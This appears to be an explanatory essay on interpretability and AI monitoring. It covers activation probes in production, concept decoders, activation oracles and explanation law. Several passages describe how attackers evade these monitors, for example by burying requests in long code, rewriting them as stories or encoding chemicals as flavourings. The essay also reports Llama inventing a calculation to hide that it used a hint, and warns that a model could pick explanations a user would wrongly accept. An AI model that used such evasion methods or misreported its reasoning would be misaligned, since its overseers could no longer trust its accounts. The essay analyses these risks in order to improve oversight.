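An explanation that suits one person may be useless to another. A developer who uses a probe to block a model's outputs needs a result for every conversation within a fraction of a second, but doesn't need a description in words. An auditor may have weeks to study one model and must be able to justify a conclusion about it. A doctor has perhaps a minute to decide whether to trust a model's recommendation about a patient.

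### What it costs to read every activation

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes about 500 tokens for each activation, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. A conversation of 10,000 tokens has 10,000 activations at any one layer, so describing them all takes

10,000 × 500 = 5,000,000 tokens

The verbalizer is a copy of the model, so this takes roughly 500 times as much computation as having the model read the conversation once. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that covering every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and that doing so throughout training is infeasible.

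A linear probe needs one dot product per activation. Activations in Llama-3.1-8B contain 4,096 numbers, so the probe needs 4,096 multiplications for each one. A model of that size needs about 8 billion multiplications to write one token, so a 500-token description takes about 4 trillion, roughly a billion times as many as the probe. The probe also uses activations that the model has already calculated to answer the user.

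Auditors can save money by describing only a sample of a transcript's activations. It takes 25,000 tokens to describe 50 activations per transcript, as Anthropic's researchers did when they measured awareness of being tested. But if a plan shows up at 10 of 10,000 positions, a random sample of 50 has about a 5 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

Training an NLA is also expensive. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 graphics processors and raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 processor-hours, or about $1,700 at $3 per processor-hour. A university group could afford this, although the figure leaves out the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the cost may be prohibitive for the largest models. Developers might not have to train a new NLA for every version of a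 model, since an NLA often still works after the model is lightly fine-tuned.

### The monitors that developers run

Google and Anthropic have both described probes that monitor activations from real traffic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind has deployed probes against misuse in versions of Gemini that the public uses. They test probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to detect because many harmless requests, such as a question about how hackers carried out a past breach, look similar.

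The researchers scored each detector by a weighted average of its errors, counting a flagged ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe they selected had an error of 2.64 per cent. Two language models that read and judged the requests did slightly better, with 2.04 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

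The simplest probe, which averages its score over all the tokens, missed 99 per cent of the attacks that researchers had placed in very long prompts full of ordinary code. To use invented numbers, suppose that a probe flags any prompt that scores above 0, and that it gives +10 to each of the 20 tokens in a request for malware and −1 to each of 980 tokens of harmless code. The average is

(20 × 10 − 980 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.78

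and the prompt gets through. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest result, which here is 10. It missed 3 per cent of the long attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless long prompts. Taking a maximum has its own risk, because a long prompt gives the probe many chances to produce one high score by accident. One design caught every long attack but also flagged 82 per cent of the harmless long prompts.

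When attacks are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 1.2 per cent can produce far more false alarms than detected attacks. If a service received 100,000 long prompts a day and 100 of them were attacks, the selected probe would catch 97 attacks and raise about 1,200 false alarms. Developers therefore use the probe alone for clear cases and pass uncertain ones to a language model. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, this combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

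*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for Claude. A linear probe screens every exchange, and a probe combined with a separate language model examines the suspicious ones. This took less than a fortieth of the computing needed to have a language model check everything. In a trial on real traffic that did not affect users, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges. During 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, nobody found one method that drew detailed answers to all eight test questions about weapons of mass destruction.

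Reading activations may also make some attacks harder. Attackers got past an earlier system by telling the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, which looked harmless to a classifier that read only the output. To give a useful answer, the model presumably has to track which chemical each flavouring stands for, so its activations may reveal the substitution. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and text classifiers seem to pick up different signals, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

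Reports about newer models support the same conclusion. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, says that probes monitor three categories of cyber use. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, reports that a probe screens all of Claude Opus 5's traffic for cyber misuse and passes flagged conversations to a language model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that its released models come with classifiers that run on inputs and outputs in real time. This description fits both probes and text classifiers.

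It is less clear what OpenAI runs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions for GPT-6 Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists monitoring of tool use among the restrictions, but OpenAI could do that monitoring from text alone. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers Tillman and Mossing tested ways to improve on plain linear probes, but their research doesn't show that OpenAI uses such probes in its products.

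None of these monitors is secure. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 42 per cent of them, and Flash missed 21 per cent.

Production monitors read a model's activations directly, but they look for a human concept, because people decide what counts as a cyberattack. This supports neither the researchers who want people to learn machine concepts nor those who want English descriptions, since the operator learns only that a score was high. An NLA could help afterwards by describing activations from the flagged exchanges. At a flag rate of 0.05 per cent, a million exchanges produce 500 flags, and describing 50 activations for each would take 12.5 million tokens. If the average exchange is 1,000 tokens long, that is a little over 1 per cent of the text the service handles.

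### A second model that answers questions

An auditor needs reasons as well as scores, and tracing circuits by hand takes hours per prompt. Jacob Steinhardt, who helped to develop LatentQA, proposes leaving most of this work to AI assistants trained for it, an approach he calls end-to-end interpretability. Developers would choose a task that an assistant can do well only if it learns something about the model's internals, such as predicting the model's behaviour from its activations. They would train the assistant on a lot of data and make it pass what it learns through a channel that people can read. More data and computing should then produce a better assistant without more human work per prompt.

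Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built such an assistant for Llama-3.1-8B, with Steinhardt as one of the authors. It has two parts. An encoder turns each activation into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder, which starts as a copy of Llama, reads the lists and answers questions in English. The encoder calculates

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

where a is the activation. W_enc a + b measures how strongly each of 32,768 concepts is present, TopK keeps the 16 strongest and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb turns those 16 back into a vector that the decoder can read.

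The earlier SAE example had four directions, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and φ = (0.8, 0.6, 0). In the hotel review's activation, (4, 3, 2), their strengths are 4, 3, 2 and 5. If the encoder can keep only one concept, it keeps φ, the strongest, and passes 5φ = (4, 3, 0) to the decoder. The decoder might be able to predict a three-star rating from this. But if the third number tracks whether the text came from a safety test, the decoder can't answer a question about that, because the encoder dropped that number.

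The encoder has to choose concepts that are useful for many different questions because it doesn't see the question being asked. The decoder answers from those concepts without seeing the original activation, so an auditor can trace its answers to a limited set of concepts and inspect each one.

Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder on web text cut into pieces of 16 tokens. Llama read two consecutive pieces, and the decoder had to predict the third from the concepts active during the second. This needed no labels. In one run, nearly a third of the concepts fell out of use, so they added a loss term that makes unused concepts more likely to become active again. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumed about its user, such as the user's job. On gender and age, which they had left out of this training, the system did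 about as well as a LatentQA decoder that could read the whole activation.

The researchers also tested whether the decoder could reveal things that Llama doesn't report about itself. They tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions, for example by presenting the request as part of a dream, and asked the decoder what Llama was thinking about. On the dream prompts, the decoder identified the harmful request half the time, while every other method, including asking Llama, succeeded less than 30 per cent of the time. On another trick, though, the decoder's success rate more than tripled when the researchers removed the limit on concepts and let it read the full activations.

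In a second experiment, Llama had to name large prime numbers that it hadn't memorised, such as the 9,973rd. The prompt contained the answer and called it a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever calculation. The decoder was much better at revealing the hint, especially without the limit on concepts.

This is less impressive than it sounds because the decoder read the activations from the message that contained the hint, so it could have reported that a shortcut was present without detecting that Llama used it. A fairer test would include easy questions with a wrong hint that Llama ignores, for which the decoder should report that Llama did not use the hint.

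Both experiments also show that limiting the number of concepts, which lets an auditor check the answers, can make those answers worse.

### Tracing an answer to its concepts

When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually says it is concerned about the user's safety. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half the time the decoder mentioned legal liability. They also found that in 48 of 50 refusals, one of the most strongly active concepts had a label that mentions legal or formal contexts and circumstances of responsibility. They consider this independent evidence that legal concerns are present, because a different method produced the label.

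The evidence is weaker than that. The decoder bases its answers on these concepts, so a concept related to law could easily lead it to talk about law, whatever Llama's reasons for refusing were. The question also invited an answer about Llama protecting itself. The concept's label begins with "tokens like '.'", so the concept may be active on almost anything that ends in a full stop. The researchers could check whether it is active on 50 harmless requests, and whether Llama still refuses when they suppress it.

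There is better support for an explanation of why Llama often says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked what Llama was considering apart from numbers, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30 per cent of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the strongest in over 90 per cent of cases. These results suggest that Llama treats the numbers as dates in September, in which case 9.11 does come after 9.9. Meng and colleagues had already found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, which confirms the explanation. The matching labels could not confirm it on their own.

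Activation oracles, which answer questions without a list of concepts, are also still unreliable. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the question. On a test for flattery, one of them got only half the answers right. But its scores for "Yes" and "No" contained information that an auditor reading only the answers would have missed. When researchers compared a case where "Yes" was correct with one where "No" was correct, the score for "Yes" relative to "No" was higher in the first case 83 per cent of the time.

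Extra training on specific detection tasks never made Bauer and colleagues' oracles better than simple linear probes, but the oracles were more useful for open questions. When asked why Qwen was about to change course in its reasoning, one oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 after reading the last 50 activations and 1.26 after reading only the last one. The higher score also exceeded Qwen's own score when it was given the full text and asked the same question. So auditors should save oracles for "why" questions, and first check whether the chain of thought already contains the answer, which Bauer and colleagues say it often does.

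Auditors can also get more reliable answers by asking the same question repeatedly. When an oracle tried to find a secret word, 47 per cent of its answers were right. Bauer and colleagues then took ten samples and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed on it. They discarded four answers in five, but 94 per cent of the remaining answers were right.

### A model that teaches its user

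Kim and colleagues want the model under study to do the explaining, an approach they call agentic interpretability. The model keeps track of what its user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the user build a mental model of it. A mental model here is a picture, even an incomplete one, that someone can use to predict what a system will do. Without information about the user, the model may explain the wrong things. Kim and colleagues compare this to having to remind a chatbot repeatedly that you are unfamiliar with string theory.

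They imagine an assistant trained on the whole history of a software project, including failed experiments and developers' discussions. It could notice what a developer has overlooked and bring it up without being asked. In a bolder proposal, which they call "open-model surgery", researchers change a model's activations while the model explains what is happening to it. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with those changes, and the researchers could check the story because they made the changes themselves.

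Surgery would work only if honest models can describe such changes accurately. Singh and colleagues found that two open models couldn't reliably distinguish a change to their activations from an odd prompt. So a model that is trying to cooperate might still give an inconsistent account.

Kim and colleagues accept that their approach is hard to evaluate. Because the user's replies shape each explanation, no two people receive the same one, and researchers can't easily repeat a conversation to see what made it work. Language models could stand in for users to some extent, but researchers would still need to measure whether the conversations help people with a task, such as debugging a model faster. A conversation also leaves nothing that other people can inspect. Kim and colleagues suggest ending it with a written report. That would help, but someone would have to check the report, because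 it would be another self-report in English.

A model that knows what its user misunderstands is also well placed to mislead them, because it can tell which false explanations they would accept. Kim and colleagues admit that a model's picture of its user can influence its behaviour in subtle and undesired ways, and argue that people should develop these methods now, while most models still cooperate. This is sensible advice for someone who wants to learn from a model, but it offers little to an auditor who has to find out whether the model is cooperating.

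### Who ends up understanding

Agentic interpretability succeeds only if the person learns something. Training rewards a concept decoder for accurate predictions, even if the people who read its answers learn very little.

In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, Llama had received data suggesting that its user was male, and the user then asked about the warning signs of hormonal imbalances. The decoder had to infer what Llama assumed about the user's gender from the concepts active during the question. Two relevant concepts had the labels "the token 'Jeff'" and "the name 'Luis'". These concepts may well have given the decoder good evidence that Llama assumed the user was a man, but a person reading their labels would probably think that the text mentioned people called Jeff and Luis.

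A trial could test whether people understand the activations themselves. One group would predict Llama's behaviour using the labels of the active concepts, another using the decoder's answers, and a third using neither. If only the decoder's answers improve predictions, people are relying on the decoder to understand the activations for them.

Relying on a specialist is often reasonable, and nobody could read every activation of a large model. But if the assistant makes a surprising claim, an auditor who doesn't understand the activations can judge it only by the assistant's past record or by running another experiment. A decoder that starts as a copy of the model may also share its blind spots.

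Steinhardt suggests keeping people involved by putting a person in the decoder's place and training the encoder to choose concepts that help the person answer questions. But Huang and colleagues used 72 million tokens of training text, and a person who made one prediction a second would need 20,000 hours to get through them. In practice, a language model would have to stand in for the person.

Whether that works depends on how closely the language model's idea of a clear explanation matches a person's. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes tools designed for AI agents to interpret, and measures their interpretability by testing whether language models understand them. The scores on these tests predicted how well agents did on later tasks, but the paper says it is unclear how well the tests measure what people can understand. If researchers use only such scores to improve explanations, the results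 could suit language models better than people.

### A doctor and a wrong recommendation

A doctor who gets a treatment recommendation from an AI system needs to notice when the system is wrong about her patient, but she doesn't need to understand the system in general. Explanations can improve her decisions on average while making her worse at noticing these errors. Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong. Without explanations, she catches 4 of the wrong ones and overrules 5 of the right ones, so she makes 85 + 4 = 89 good decisions. With persuasive explanations, she overrules only 2 of the right ones but catches only 3 of the wrong ones, so she makes 88 + 3 = 91. A study that counted only good decisions would conclude that the explanations helped, even though she caught fewer errors.

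Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases that included chest X-rays. They saw AI predictions, some of which came from a model with a deliberate bias, such as judging by a patient's age. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had supposedly influenced the prediction. Without AI predictions, clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time.

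| AI prediction | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| From a standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| From a biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model hurt much more than the standard model helped, and the heat maps reduced that harm by only about two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some maps highlighted parts of the image that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, but the clinicians still had to notice this and work out what it meant. A sentence such as "this prediction depends mostly on the patient's age" might have worked better, provided it was true, but the study didn't test that.

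Showing people exactly how a model works can also fail to protect them from its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a formula simple enough to calculate by hand. People who could see a short formula were better at predicting its output, but people who could see the formula's workings were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because the details distracted them.

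Fluent explanations in English can lead users to rely more on wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes along with an AI system's suggested exits. When the mazes were hard and the explanation made a suggestion much easier to check, people followed fewer wrong suggestions.

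For a doctor, the most useful explanation may therefore be a checkable claim about the patient rather than the model's internals, such as "there is fluid at the base of the left lung". She can check this on the X-ray. That wouldn't tell her whether the model used the fluid in its prediction, but she may not need to know. Faithfulness to the model's internals matters most to the people who choose and test the system for the hospital, because a model that reaches correct diagnoses from the patient's age will fail on different patients.

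### What EU law asks for

The patient may also want an explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of some decisions that rely on an AI system's output. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Most software that recommends treatments isn't on this list, but systems that triage emergency patients are.

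Article 86 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could say that the system gave an applicant a low score, mainly because of missed payments, and that an employee confirmed the refusal. The article doesn't require anyone to examine activations. But if the score depended on the applicant's address, the bank's explanation would be false, and a bank that only asked a language model for its reasons might never find out.

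EU data protection law has a related rule for fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. It held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the system actually applied. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula isn't enough. An attribution graph would be too hard for an ordinary person to understand, and an unchecked self-report might not describe what the system actually did. The court also suggested telling people how different personal data would have changed the result, which a company can find out by running the system again with changed data.

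Article 86 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the Act's main duties for Annex III systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the rules about which systems count as high-risk. Anyone who relies on it before December 2027 may therefore face a dispute over whether it applies yet.

### Who can look inside

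The bank and the hospital probably use their models over the internet, sending and receiving text. Most outside researchers have the same kind of access to the most capable models. What they can learn depends on how much access the developer gives them.

| Method | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Self-reports and planted hints | Text |
| Probe | Activations from at least one layer, and labelled examples |
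| Steering | The ability to change activations |
| NLA or concept decoder | Activations, and usually a copy of the model to start from |
| Attribution graph | The weights |

People who study open models can use every method in the table, which is why so many independent checks of NLAs and SAEs involve Gemma, Llama and Qwen. A good result on one of these models doesn't show that the method works on a larger closed model.

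Developers have good reason to guard their weights, since anyone who stole them could remove a model's safeguards. According to Campus Technology, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation and encrypted the saved copies of GPT-6 Astra when the model reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. Outside checks become more important as models become more dangerous, but they also become harder for developers to allow. Releasing an NLA would not avoid the problem, because its two halves are modified copies of the model.

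A developer could instead let outsiders run experiments on the developer's computers. An auditor could submit prompts and a probe's weights and get back only the scores, or choose positions in a transcript and get back a verbalizer's text for them. The model's weights would stay with the developer. The auditor would have to trust that the results came from the right model, but could test the set-up. For example, the auditor could ask the developer to include a model with a hidden motive known only to a third party, then see whether the tools find the motive.

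Outsiders without access to a model's internals can still plant hints in its prompts, compare its answers with its explanations and look for contradictions. These tests can catch false self-reports, but they can't show what the model represented and left out of its explanations. A doctor using the model and her patient can check even less, because the explanation they see is usually the model's own, and they have neither the time nor the access to test it.
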